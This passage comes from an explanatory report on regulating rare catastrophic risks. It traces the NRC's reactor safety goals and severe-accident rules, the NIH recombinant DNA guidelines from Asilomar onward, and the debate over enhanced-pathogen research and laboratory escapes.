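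But the three Fukushima meltdowns were not independent. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The emergency generators started as designed and powered the cooling systems until the tsunami flooded the plant and disabled nearly all of them, so having spares was little use. If Fukushima counts as a single accident, the record is three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years, or about one in 6,700. If one accident were expected in that many reactor-years, the chance of three or more would be about 8%.

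Those odds are not enough to reject the estimate. The comparison favors the estimate by giving analysts credit for a shared cause that they left out. But it also counts Chernobyl against the estimate, even though Rasmussen's team studied only two American plants and Chernobyl had a very different design. American reactors have had no meltdown in more than 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island. That record is consistent with a rate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year, but on its own it shows only that the rate is below about one in 1,500, with 95% confidence.

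Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, said in a 2015 lecture that WASH-1400 had missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". His judgement is reasonable for the failures that WASH-1400 modelled in detail, which began inside the plant. Later studies covered earthquakes, floods and fires more fully.

### From Class 9 to a safety goal

After Three Mile Island, the NRC could no longer treat severe accidents as not credible. In 1980 it stopped excluding Class 9 (beyond-design-basis) accidents from environmental reviews and gave notice that it might write binding design criteria for severe accidents. Five years later it withdrew that notice and adopted a policy statement instead.

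The NRC's *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) describes accidents beyond the design basis as the main risk to the public from reactors. The NRC still concluded that, after the changes made since Three Mile Island, existing plants posed no undue risk and needed no immediate new rules. It planned a systematic search of each plant for weaknesses, because every plant-specific risk assessment had found some, and operators could usually fix them cheaply. Developers of new designs would have to complete a probabilistic risk assessment. Environmental groups objected that the NRC relied too heavily on such assessments. The final policy gave priority to conventional engineering analysis and used risk assessment as a supplement.

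A policy statement does not bind companies directly. The NRC made risk assessment compulsory for new standard designs in 1989, when it adopted Part 52 of its regulations.

In August 1986, four months after Chernobyl, the NRC also stated how safe it thought reactors should be. For a typical person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the limit was:

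0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000 per year

This is one in two million. A second goal applies the same 0.1% to cancer deaths among people within ten miles. The background rate is about 2 in 1,000 a year, so the limit is about 2 in a million a year.

Engineers can't measure such small risks to a plant's neighbours, so NRC staff use simpler targets. One is that a large early release of radioactivity should happen no more than once in 100,000 reactor-years. A plant that just meets this target also meets the goal for prompt deaths if a typical neighbour's chance of being killed by such a release is below one in 20.

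The goals have two weaknesses. They cover only deaths, but the Fukushima accident drove about 150,000 people from their homes and caused no prompt deaths from radiation. The probabilities are also too small to check against experience. AEC staff had earlier suggested an informal limit of one in ten million per year for any single accident scenario. Confirming that with 95% confidence would take 30 million reactor-years without such an accident, or about 75,000 years for 400 reactors. The one-in-a-million limit on the chance of releasing material brought back from Mars is also too small to check this way.

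The NRC uses the goals to guide its rules but does not require each plant to meet them. An operator doesn't break the law simply because a risk assessment shows that a plant's risk is above the goal.

### When cost counts

The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, governs when the NRC may require changes to a plant it has already licensed. The NRC must require a change, regardless of cost, if it is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public or to bring the plant into compliance with existing rules. Any other change must bring a substantial increase in safety that justifies the cost. A federal court struck down an earlier version in 1987 because it could have let the NRC weigh costs in deciding what adequate protection required, and the NRC rewrote the rule the following year.

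Accident probabilities can decide whether an improvement passes the cost test. Suppose a plant has 20 years left to run, and a $50 million modification would eliminate a type of accident that would cost $100 billion and has an estimated frequency of one in 100,000 per year. The expected benefit is 1/100,000 × 20 × $100 billion, or $20 million, before discounting, so the modification would fail the test. If analysts had overlooked a shared cause of failures and the true frequency were ten times higher, the benefit would be $200 million and the modification would pass.

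The commissioners have to judge whether a change is needed for adequate protection, because the NRC has never reduced that standard to a single number. This classification may matter more than the calculation that follows it.

### Four duties beyond the design basis

Over 35 years the NRC adopted four main rules against particular accidents that the traditional design basis did not cover.

| Rule | Adopted | What prompted it | Main duty |
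|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to shut down (50.62) | 1984 | Epler's warning and two failures in service | Install separate equipment in case the normal shutdown system fails |
| Station blackout (50.63) | 1988 | Risk studies and experience of power failures | Withstand the loss of all alternating-current power for a set time, then recover |
| Aircraft impact (50.150) | 2009 | The attacks of 11 September 2001 | Design new reactors to limit the damage from a large airliner |
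| Mitigation (50.155) | 2019 | Fukushima and the 2001 attacks | Keep plans and equipment for cooling the fuel after extreme events |

The dispute over failed shutdowns lasted 15 years and ended only after precursor events. In 1980, many of the control rods at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama failed to go fully into the core. In February 1983, the automatic shutdown system at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed twice in four days because poor maintenance had affected both of its supposedly independent circuit breakers. Operators shut the reactor down by hand. The 1984 rule requires specific equipment. Boiling-water reactors, for example, need a second way of inserting the control rods and a system for injecting boron, which absorbs neutrons.

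The blackout rule took longer to adopt. WASH-1400 identified a complete loss of power as an important danger in 1975, but the NRC did not adopt the rule until 1988, when it justified the rule as an improvement worth its cost. Each operator must show that its plant can cope with a blackout for a period that depends on the reliability of its generators and the local grid, typically four or eight hours. The damaged reactors at Fukushima were without grid power for more than a week.

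The aircraft rule applies to new designs. Applicants must show that after an airliner strike the core would stay cooled or the containment would remain intact, with little action by operators, and they must also protect the spent fuel. In 2009 the NRC did not consider the rule necessary for adequate protection. It concluded, without quantifying the benefits, that they outweighed the cost, mainly because engineers would learn how their designs would perform in a strike.

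After Fukushima, the NRC treated emergency cooling as a matter of adequate protection. It issued orders in 2012 and turned them into a general rule in 2019. Operators must be able to keep the core and spent fuel cooled, and the containment working, after a natural disaster that cuts off power. They keep portable pumps and generators and can get more from two national depots. The rule also carries over an earlier duty to plan for fires and explosions that destroy a large part of a plant.

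The commissioners disagreed over how severe a natural disaster this equipment had to survive. In 2012 the NRC had told operators to recalculate the earthquakes and floods their sites might face, and many of the new estimates exceeded those used in the original designs. NRC staff drafted a rule that would have required operators to protect the equipment against the recalculated hazards. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove that requirement. The majority preferred to decide plant by plant whether the new estimates justified changes. The dissenting commissioners argued that this discarded a main lesson of Fukushima, where the tsunami was higher than the plant's defences. The decision avoided imposing one solution on very different sites, but it left operators without a general duty to prepare for hazards their own studies had found.

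### The rules under review

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations (Executive Order 14300). One provision calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds", so that safety assessments focus on "credible, realistic risks".

In 2019, Congress required the NRC to create a licensing route for any type of reactor. The agency proposed one, known as Part 53, in October 2024 and announced the final version in March 2026 (NRC, 2026). Earlier rules assumed water-cooled reactors, so developers of other designs had to request exemptions from requirements that made no sense for them. Applicants can choose whether to use Part 53, but those who do must carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. In *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, an advocacy group, supported using overall measures of risk in the new route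 but cautioned that they could not establish adequate protection on their own.

In April 2026 the NRC set an expiry date for the aircraft rule under a separate order, Executive Order 14270, on energy regulation. According to the NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026), the aircraft rule will lapse on 8 April 2027 unless the agency extends it. The agency can do so for up to five years at a time, after inviting comments on the rule's costs and benefits. If the rule lapses, existing plants would keep their analyses on file, but some operators could alter aircraft-related features under the ordinary procedure for plant changes.

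The NRC argues that aviation security has improved and that other rules still cover aircraft. Applicants must assess the risk of accidental crashes when they choose a site, and the 2019 mitigation rule covers fires and explosions from a deliberate attack. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argued in Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) that the rule's cumulative cost outweighs the added safety now that many companies are proposing reactors.

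Critics, including agencies in Nevada and New York, persuaded the NRC to postpone the change and answer their objections. Some pointed out that the mitigation rule covers the response after an impact, while the aircraft rule makes engineers consider an impact while they can still change the design. The NRC accepted that the two rules have "slightly different objectives". It also acknowledged that some advanced reactors may lack the thick containments that protect large conventional plants, although smaller buildings and passive cooling would partly compensate. The NRC cites this as a reason compliance would cost more than it assumed in 2009. But an impact assessment could also reveal more about a design with less built-in protection. The agency has promised a full cost-benefit analysis before it removes the rule.

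The NRC's broader proposal of July 2026 would leave the shutdown and blackout duties in place. For other accidents, it would define design-basis and beyond-design-basis events partly by how often the initial disturbance occurs. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting, shows three levels of treatment:

- Design-basis events would still require the traditional pessimistic analysis.
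- Beyond-design-basis events would need only a realistic analysis, in which all equipment works unless the initial event disables it.
- The remaining events, apparently the rarest, would receive no regulatory treatment unless a rule specifically requires it.

The new definitions would bind future applicants, while existing operators could choose to adopt them. The NRC acknowledges that applicants could drop some events as non-credible if no regulation names them. The proposal would also expand the practical use of risk models. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that operators could use estimates of meltdown frequency to show that a plant change needs no prior approval. Applicants could also propose their own risk-based alternatives to fixed limits on temperature, pressure or dose.

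There is a good case for much of this. WASH-1400 showed that regulators had concentrated on the largest pipe break while smaller failures posed more risk. A fixed list of accidents for water-cooled reactors may also not suit other designs. The NRC (2026) says the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism" and speed up the building of safe reactors. It estimates that the agency and the industry would together save $1.86 billion, before discounting.

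The history of the four duties is a reason for caution about the lowest category. All four reactor vendors once argued that a failed shutdown was not credible. A failed shutdown or a blackout can begin with an ordinary disturbance and become dangerous because several systems then fail together. Sorting accidents by how often they start may not reveal the next such combination. A full risk assessment could reveal it, but the NRC chose the simpler method partly so that applicants under the older Part 50 rules would not need one. New designs also have little or no operating history from which to estimate failure rates.

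In October 2026, the NRC completed the first major change to its reactor regulations under Executive Order 14300, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). The new rule lets applicants rely on test results from government demonstration reactors, but they must identify any differences from their own plant that could affect safety. Such tests can improve estimates of how often common faults occur, but a few years of operation reveal little about a failure expected once in 100,000 years.

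The NRC planned to publish the final version of its July proposal in December 2026, though its chairman had said that the commissioners' review might run into early 2027. In November the NRC also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent body that Epler advised in 1969. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the committee will concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" technology and other important safety issues. Epler's warning concerned conventional reactors that the AEC was already licensing. The committee could still take up a similar warning, because its work includes emerging safety issues, but it will have fewer routine reviews in which to find such a problem.

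## Experiments on the hazard itself: the recombinant DNA rules

Molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species in the early 1970s. They could not calculate the danger as reactor engineers could, because they had no equation for the spread of an altered microbe and no failure rates to combine. But they could test parts of the feared disaster in a laboratory by growing microbes, feeding them to animals and counting the survivors. The first US rules rested mostly on guesses, and officials relaxed them as results came in.

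The technique relies on enzymes that cut DNA at particular points. A scientist cuts open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their main chromosome, and lets a piece of foreign DNA join the cut ends. The scientist then puts the enlarged loop into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that the insert is usually one gene or less, added to a cell that already has thousands.

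### What scientists feared

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, with bacterial DNA. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in his laboratory, would then test whether the bacterium *Escherichia coli* could reproduce the combined DNA. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a culture dish behave like tumour cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. By June, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Mertz had isolated a suitable plasmid and put it back into *E. coli*.

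Mertz described the plan at a summer course, and on 28 June her instructor, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, called Berg to object. Pollack feared that escaped bacteria might carry a human cancer agent into people's intestines. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment that autumn.

Some evidence about SV40 was reassuring. The virus had contaminated polio vaccine given to several million people in the 1950s, and scientists who reviewed the records in January 1973 found no sign of a change in cancer rates, though they knew a fuller study was needed. The vaccine record also could not show what would happen if gut bacteria kept copying the virus's genes.

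Scientists could imagine other routes to harm. A harmless bacterium might acquire a gene for a toxin or for antibiotic resistance. It might release a hormone inside the body, or pass its foreign DNA to a human cell and disturb the cell's growth. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, reviewed these possibilities in its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) and stated that nobody knew of a case in which the technique had created a hazardous agent.

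For most of these disasters to happen, a microbe would have to escape, survive, keep the foreign gene and make a working product from it. NIH argued that survival was unlikely because unneeded genes usually slow a bacterium's growth. It calculated that if an altered strain made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than its natural rival, the strain would fall to one cell in a million after just over 200 generations. At one generation an hour, that takes less than nine days. But a gene for antibiotic resistance could help the strain to spread.

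Scientists also did not know whether bacteria could express the genes of complex organisms. Yeast DNA enabled some *E. coli* cells to grow without a nutrient they had previously needed, which was an early sign that they might. Scientists could learn more only by doing some of the experiments that had caused the worry.

### From the moratorium to the Guidelines

By 1973, new enzymes for cutting DNA had made it much easier to join DNA from different sources. Scientists who heard about these results at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy asked Paul Berg to chair a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment, though no law required them to. The first kind would give bacteria new toxin genes or new forms of antibiotic resistance, and the second would join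 DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting.

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of NIH later in 1975, reconstructs the meeting from recordings and interviews in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, urged participants to use microbes too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the last morning, the organisers proposed resuming most work under safeguards matched to its estimated danger and postponing the most dangerous experiments. Only four or five people voted against the proposal, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted the moratorium to end without such detailed restrictions.

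The new NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the next day and adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. It then spent most of the year writing its own. Most critics of an early draft thought it too lax. In December 1975 the committee compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Its members admitted in the introduction that the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon" but not known without better data.

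The *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* records that outside reviewers disagreed about how to handle this uncertainty. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned that a release would be irreversible because, unlike the pesticide DDT, which people could stop making, a microbe would reproduce itself. He wanted scientists to use organisms not associated with people or animals. Berg replied that *E. coli* was the best-understood organism available and therefore the easiest to make safe. The ethicist Daniel Callahan thought worried members of the public should get the benefit of the doubt, but still found the draft reasonable.

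Fredrickson held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the final Guidelines on 23 June. NIH (1976) described them in its announcement as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

### The containment grid

The Guidelines combined two kinds of protection. Physical containment keeps microbes inside the laboratory, and biological containment makes them unlikely to survive if they get out. There were four physical levels:

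| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard practice on an open bench |
| P2 | Restricted access during experiments; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that throws many droplets into the air |
| P3 | A separate laboratory with inward airflow; all work with open vessels takes place in safety cabinets |
| P4 | An isolated building or zone with airlocks and showers; scientists work through gloves fixed to sealed cabinets |

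The three biological levels applied to *E. coli* K-12, a strain taken from a patient in the 1920s and grown in laboratories ever since. EK1 meant ordinary K-12 with plasmids or viruses that rarely spread to other bacteria. For EK2, scientists had to weaken this system genetically until no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA under conditions that imitated the outside world. EK3 set the same limit but also required tests in animals and other realistic settings to confirm it.

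The EK2 limit is an acceptance criterion that scientists could check by counting bacteria. Suppose a worker accidentally swallows 1,000 EK2 cells. The expected number of survivors is:

1,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 1/100,000

A ten-litre culture with a billion cells per millilitre contains 10 trillion cells. If all of them escaped, the same limit would allow 100,000 to survive. Biological containment therefore protects much less against a large spill. Scientists needed special approval to grow more than ten litres of a culture known to make a harmful product.

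To place an experiment in the grid, a scientist first looked up the source of the DNA. In a "shotgun" experiment, the scientist cuts up all of an organism's DNA and copies the fragments without knowing what each contains. The requirements included these:

| Source of the fragments | Minimum containment |
|---|---|
| Adult primate tissue | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
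| Adult tissue from frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Most plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

A scientist copying fragments from an adult monkey's liver would therefore need a P4 laboratory, of which the United States had very few, or an EK3 strain. P3 and EK2 were enough for uncontaminated embryonic tissue, because an embryo is less likely to have picked up viruses. The scientist could lower either kind of containment by one step after purifying the desired gene to 99% and showing that it was free of harmful genes.

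The rules ranked DNA from species more closely related to humans as more dangerous because it might contain viruses able to infect people and could combine more easily with human DNA. This reasoning was plausible, but nobody had measured the difference in risk between a monkey gene and a frog gene.

The Guidelines banned some experiments outright. Scientists could not copy DNA from the more dangerous pathogens or insert genes for potent toxins. They could not make plant diseases more virulent, or give microbes drug resistance that they didn't acquire naturally if this might make a useful drug less effective. The Guidelines also prohibited all deliberate release of altered organisms, although the draft would have allowed it after tests had left no reasonable doubt of safety.

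### Who had to obey

The Guidelines bound NIH's own laboratories and the institutions that took its grants and contracts. NIH could end the funding of anyone who broke the rules. Each institution had to set up a biohazards committee, which certified every year that the laboratories and their staff met the requirements. NIH's grant reviewers checked separately that scientists had chosen the right containment level. The other federal agencies that funded recombinant DNA research soon adopted the same rules.

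An earlier episode suggests why a penalty was useful. In the early 1970s Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, shared certain hybrid viruses only with scientists who signed a safety agreement. Fredrickson reports that some of them broke it. NIH later used its stronger power against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried in 1980 to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission. It penalised his existing grants and restricted new ones for three years. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters recounts the case in the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir.

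A company using its own money could ignore the Guidelines. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to cover private industry, and members of Congress introduced bills, some with heavy penalties. Talbot counts 16 bills in 1977 alone, while Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, counts 12 for the whole Congress of 1977–78. Legislators disagreed about whether a federal law should stop cities from setting stricter rules, and scientists' organisations lobbied hard against the proposals. None of the bills reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

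NIH instead invited companies to comply voluntarily, and 51 had registered safety committees by 1983. Companies had some incentive to comply because they could obtain official approval for large-scale production of substances such as human insulin.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than Congress. In 1976 its city council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a board of residents studied the question. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted its report in February 1977, and the resulting ordinance bound every laboratory in the city, regardless of who funded the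 work. Several other towns and two states, New York and Maryland, also made the NIH rules compulsory.

Britain used its workplace safety law to regulate genetic manipulation. The Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations 1978 required anyone planning such work, in a university or a company, to notify both the safety regulator and the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. The group included trade unionists and representatives of the public as well as scientists. The regulations did not prescribe a containment level for each experiment, so the group could change its advice without new legislation.

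In 1979 the British group began to estimate risk from three factors: the chance that the microbe or its DNA would reach vulnerable cells, the chance that the foreign gene would work there, and the harm its product could do. These factors matched the steps of an accident more closely than the American ranking by relatedness to humans did. Scientists still had to rely on judgment for many of the values.

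### Easier to amend, but not at first

NIH deliberately issued guidelines instead of regulations, which would have had more legal force. An agency normally has to follow formal procedures to change a regulation, and Fredrickson feared that these would prevent the rules from keeping up with new evidence.

Even so, the first revision took 30 months. In the 1976 text, NIH promised regular review but set out no procedure for it, and its staff lacked the authority to make even minor changes. The advisory committee began revising the Guidelines in January 1977. NIH then held a public hearing, consulted specialists on viruses and plant diseases, and prepared an environmental assessment. The health department's lawyers held another hearing. Fredrickson recalls that the Guidelines were practically frozen while the science moved ahead.

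The revised version, which took effect on 2 January 1979, added a procedure for amendments. Anyone could propose a change. NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public and voted, and an NIH official decided. NIH issued 13 sets of changes between April 1979 and August 1982. By contrast, the commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took eight years to respond to the agency's draft replacement for its cladding limits.

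### Testing the microbe

Some of the useful experiments were already under way when NIH wrote the first Guidelines. Researchers had fed people and calves very large doses of E. coli K-12, and it did not usually settle in the gut. In calves given antibiotics, the relevant kind of plasmid moved to other bacteria at an estimated rate of no more than about one in 10 billion per day. Antibiotics could make colonisation easier by killing competing bacteria, so under the draft Guidelines people taking them were to avoid the work until a week after treatment.

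At a workshop held to design safer strains, Stanley Falkow, a specialist in disease-causing bacteria, described a more direct test in which researchers gave K-12 two plasmids that can make ordinary *E. coli* cause diarrhoea. The altered K-12 colonised calves more successfully but was no more able to make them ill. This was good evidence that causing disease takes more than one or two genes. But Falkow and others cautioned that K-12 might still pass its foreign DNA to hardier bacteria in the gut.

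Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama tried to build a strain of *E. coli* that would die outside the laboratory. His group disabled genes the bacterium needs to make its cell wall, so that it should burst without a special nutrient. Some of the bacteria still survived passing through rats' intestines, because they made a slimy coating that let them live without a proper wall. The group had not foreseen this and discovered it only by testing the strain in conditions that resembled an escape. After removing the genes for the coating, the group could detect no survivors.

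In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met with molecular biologists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what was known about K-12. According to Talbot, they agreed that it was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Fredrickson later acknowledged that the people who wrote the first Guidelines should have consulted such specialists much earlier. The Falmouth conclusion removed the main reason to fear an epidemic of altered K-12, but it was less decisive about the danger that K-12 would pass DNA to other organisms.

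Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, tested the fear that had led Pollack to telephone Berg. They chose polyoma, a virus that can cause tumours in mice. It infects mice very easily, and infected mice produce antibodies, so a blood test can reveal even an infection that causes no illness. The team inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and put the plasmids into weakened K-12. They then gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection and looked for antibodies. They worked in a P4 laboratory because the Guidelines required strict containment for animal viruses.

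Opponents sued in May 1977 to stop the study. A federal court refused in March 1978, finding that NIH had properly considered the consequences. The team published its main results in 1979: mice given the live bacteria did not become infected. Purified plasmid DNA was not infectious either, unless the researchers first cut the viral DNA out of it.

In the one exception, the team inserted two copies of the viral DNA end to end into a virus that infects bacteria. When injected into mice, the product could cause infection, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. Polyoma's DNA is normally a closed loop, and inserting one copy breaks the loop open. Two copies in a row contain the complete sequence unbroken, so a mouse cell can restore the loop. The risk therefore depended on how the DNA was arranged as well as where it came from.

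These results made the original SV40 scenario seem much less likely, because putting a tumour virus into gut bacteria had turned out to be a poor way to spread it. But no set of animal tests can exclude a rare event. If none of 100 mice becomes infected, experimenters can be 95% confident only that the infection rate at that dose is below about 3%. They can compensate by giving much larger doses than an accident would. Studying one virus also reveals little about toxin genes or microbes hardier than K-12.

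### How far the rules relaxed

The version that took effect in January 1979, which drew directly on the Falmouth conclusions, lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted those NIH considered least hazardous. Later amendments, which could draw on the polyoma results, extended the exemptions and removed many requirements for advance approval. By 1982 the exemptions covered most standard work with K-12.

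Talbot notes that most recombinant DNA work used K-12, so the exemptions probably covered more than half of the field, though Talbot gives no percentage. Some experiments still needed approval from a local committee or from NIH.

In 1980 and 1981 NIH considered abolishing the advisory committee and turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code. Some of the Asilomar organisers supported the idea. Fredrickson instead kept the committee and the funding condition but relaxed the rules further.

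The Guidelines have lasted half a century and also cover synthetic DNA and RNA. Under the version that took effect in September 2024, compliance remains a condition of NIH funding, and most routine work with *E. coli* K-12 is exempt. In 2019 NIH replaced the original advisory committee with one that studies new biotechnologies more broadly, and in 2025 it began a review to modernise its biosafety oversight. Separate policies address research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

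### Evidence or self-protection?

Admirers of this history see it as a model of rules that loosen as evidence accumulates. The 1976 Guidelines required high containment at first and allowed it to be lowered only after a substantiated change in the estimated risk. Walters, who served on the advisory committee, argues that caution was reasonable given what scientists knew in the mid-1970s, and that it delayed research by two or three years at most.

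The order of events complicates this account, because the first major relaxation took effect before Rowe and Martin had published their results. NIH did not adopt a formal plan for assessing risks until September 1979. Two British bacteriologists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass on its plasmids, so the early relaxation owed a good deal to existing knowledge of bacteriology that the molecular biologists had not fully used. Strict containment also slowed some of the experiments that could have measured the danger. NIH did change the rules in response to evidence, but it might have done so sooner if the first committee had included more experts on infection and NIH had planned the risk experiments from the start.

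Critics have argued that scientists were mainly protecting their work from outside control. Berg chose the people invited to Asilomar, and nearly all were scientists in the field. Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the conference did not formally discuss it. On the last evening, lawyers warned the participants about lawsuits and government regulation. According to Fredrickson, the warnings made them more determined to reach an agreement of their own.

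Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, places this dispute within a wider argument of the time. Radical scientists wanted the public to help decide which research should happen at all. Reformers wanted open discussion but thought scientists should lead on policy because they had the expertise to weigh the risks. The Asilomar organisers' approach was much closer to the reformers'.

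The rules also concentrated on accidents. NIH gave deliberate misuse a single paragraph in its long impact statement and called the subject hypothetical. It cited a government lawyer's opinion that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited weapons made with recombinant DNA. Peterson observes that progress towards such agreements had eased fears of germ warfare by then, which helps to explain why NIH said so little about misuse. But a treaty between states does little to stop a thief or a rogue employee, and the containment grid was not designed to stop them either.

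Self-interest alone does not explain the scientists' behaviour. They drew attention to a danger that nobody else had noticed and paused promising work in a competitive field. NIH then wrote stricter rules than the scientists had proposed. The Cambridge board is also evidence in their favour, since residents with no stake in the research examined the safety case for months and largely accepted it.

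The public gained a larger role, mostly because people outside the laboratories pressed for it. After the health department's 1978 hearing, the national committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to be knowledgeable about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each local committee had to include two people from outside the institution to represent the community. These members could influence how safely scientists did the work, but the Guidelines gave them no role in deciding whether society wanted genetic engineering or who should benefit from it.

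## Inference from smaller accidents: engineered pathogens and mirror organisms

The scientists at Asilomar feared that they might accidentally make a harmless bacterium dangerous. By 2011 two teams of virologists had deliberately altered a deadly influenza virus to see whether it could spread between mammals. Nobody could test what such a virus would do to a human population, so US officials had to judge the danger from smaller events. Laboratory workers had caught the pathogens they studied, a few had infected other people, and human activity had probably caused one influenza pandemic.

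### The ferret experiments

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes a gain of function, in the broadest sense, as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced trait. This includes altering a bacterium to make human insulin, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat.

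H5N1 influenza circulates mainly among birds. Between 2003 and the end of 2011, the World Health Organization (WHO) confirmed almost 600 human infections, and nearly 60% of those patients died. The true death rate was probably lower, because doctors rarely test people with mild illness. The virus hardly ever passed from person to person, and some virologists doubted that it could ever do so easily.

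Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested whether H5N1 could become contagious among mammals. They used ferrets, which catch and transmit influenza much as people do. Both groups produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages, which showed that it could. The experiments were weaker evidence about a human pandemic, because a virus that spreads among ferrets may spread poorly among people, and the ferrets that caught these viruses through the air did not die.

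In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended that journals leave out the methods of two H5N1 studies, in case someone copied them. The advisers changed their minds after seeing revised papers, and both studies appeared in 2012. H5N1 researchers voluntarily halted their work until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Supporters of the research argued that the results would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses. Critics thought that safer methods could provide much of the same knowledge.

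### Escapes on record

SARS, a coronavirus disease, killed about 800 people in the natural outbreak of 2002–03. After it ended, the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. In Singapore, a student studying West Nile virus did not know that the sample also contained the SARS virus. In Beijing, researchers worked in an ordinary laboratory with material that staff wrongly believed they had inactivated. One of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five more people. Health officials traced and quarantined hundreds of contacts, and the Beijing outbreak ended at nine cases.

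These infections are good evidence that trained staff can carry a dangerous virus out of a laboratory without knowing it. They are less informative about influenza, which is harder to stop by quarantine because people can spread it before they feel ill.

The influenza outbreak of 1977 was much larger. An H1N1 strain that had disappeared 20 years earlier returned in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It mostly infected people in their mid-twenties or younger, because older people had already been exposed to related strains. Its genes were nearly identical to those of samples from about 1950. Influenza mutates steadily as it circulates, so the virus had almost certainly been kept frozen in the intervening decades.

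Nobody knows how the H1N1 influenza strain behind the 1977 outbreak got out. In 2015 the biosecurity specialists Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued that a failed vaccine trial was more likely than a laboratory accident. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* instead counts the outbreak among those probably caused by laboratory accidents and similar incidents. On either account, the strain was an old natural one that nobody had made more dangerous.

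Most parts of the feared disaster have happened separately: an infected worker, spread from a worker to other people, a worldwide outbreak that people probably started, and an altered virus that spreads among mammals. Nobody has established that an enhanced pathogen has caused a pandemic.

Some officials and scientists believe that COVID-19 was such a case. They point out that the pandemic began in Wuhan, far from the bats that carry the virus's closest known relatives, and that the Wuhan Institute of Virology collected and altered related coronaviruses. They also object that China has withheld relevant records. Scientists who favour a natural origin note that many early cases clustered around a market selling live wild animals, where investigators found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible species in the same stalls. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and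 no public record shows that the institute had the virus before the outbreak.

A WHO expert group concluded in June 2025 that the available evidence leaned towards an animal source for SARS-CoV-2 but could not exclude a laboratory accident. US intelligence agencies have reached conflicting conclusions, mostly with low confidence. Even if the virus came from a laboratory, it might not have been enhanced, since a researcher could have caught a natural virus while collecting or growing it.

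This dispute sets pathogen research apart from the reactor and recombinant DNA cases. Some people who want stricter rules think they are responding to a disaster that has already killed millions, while others think they are preventing one that has not yet happened.

### Why the risk estimates disagree

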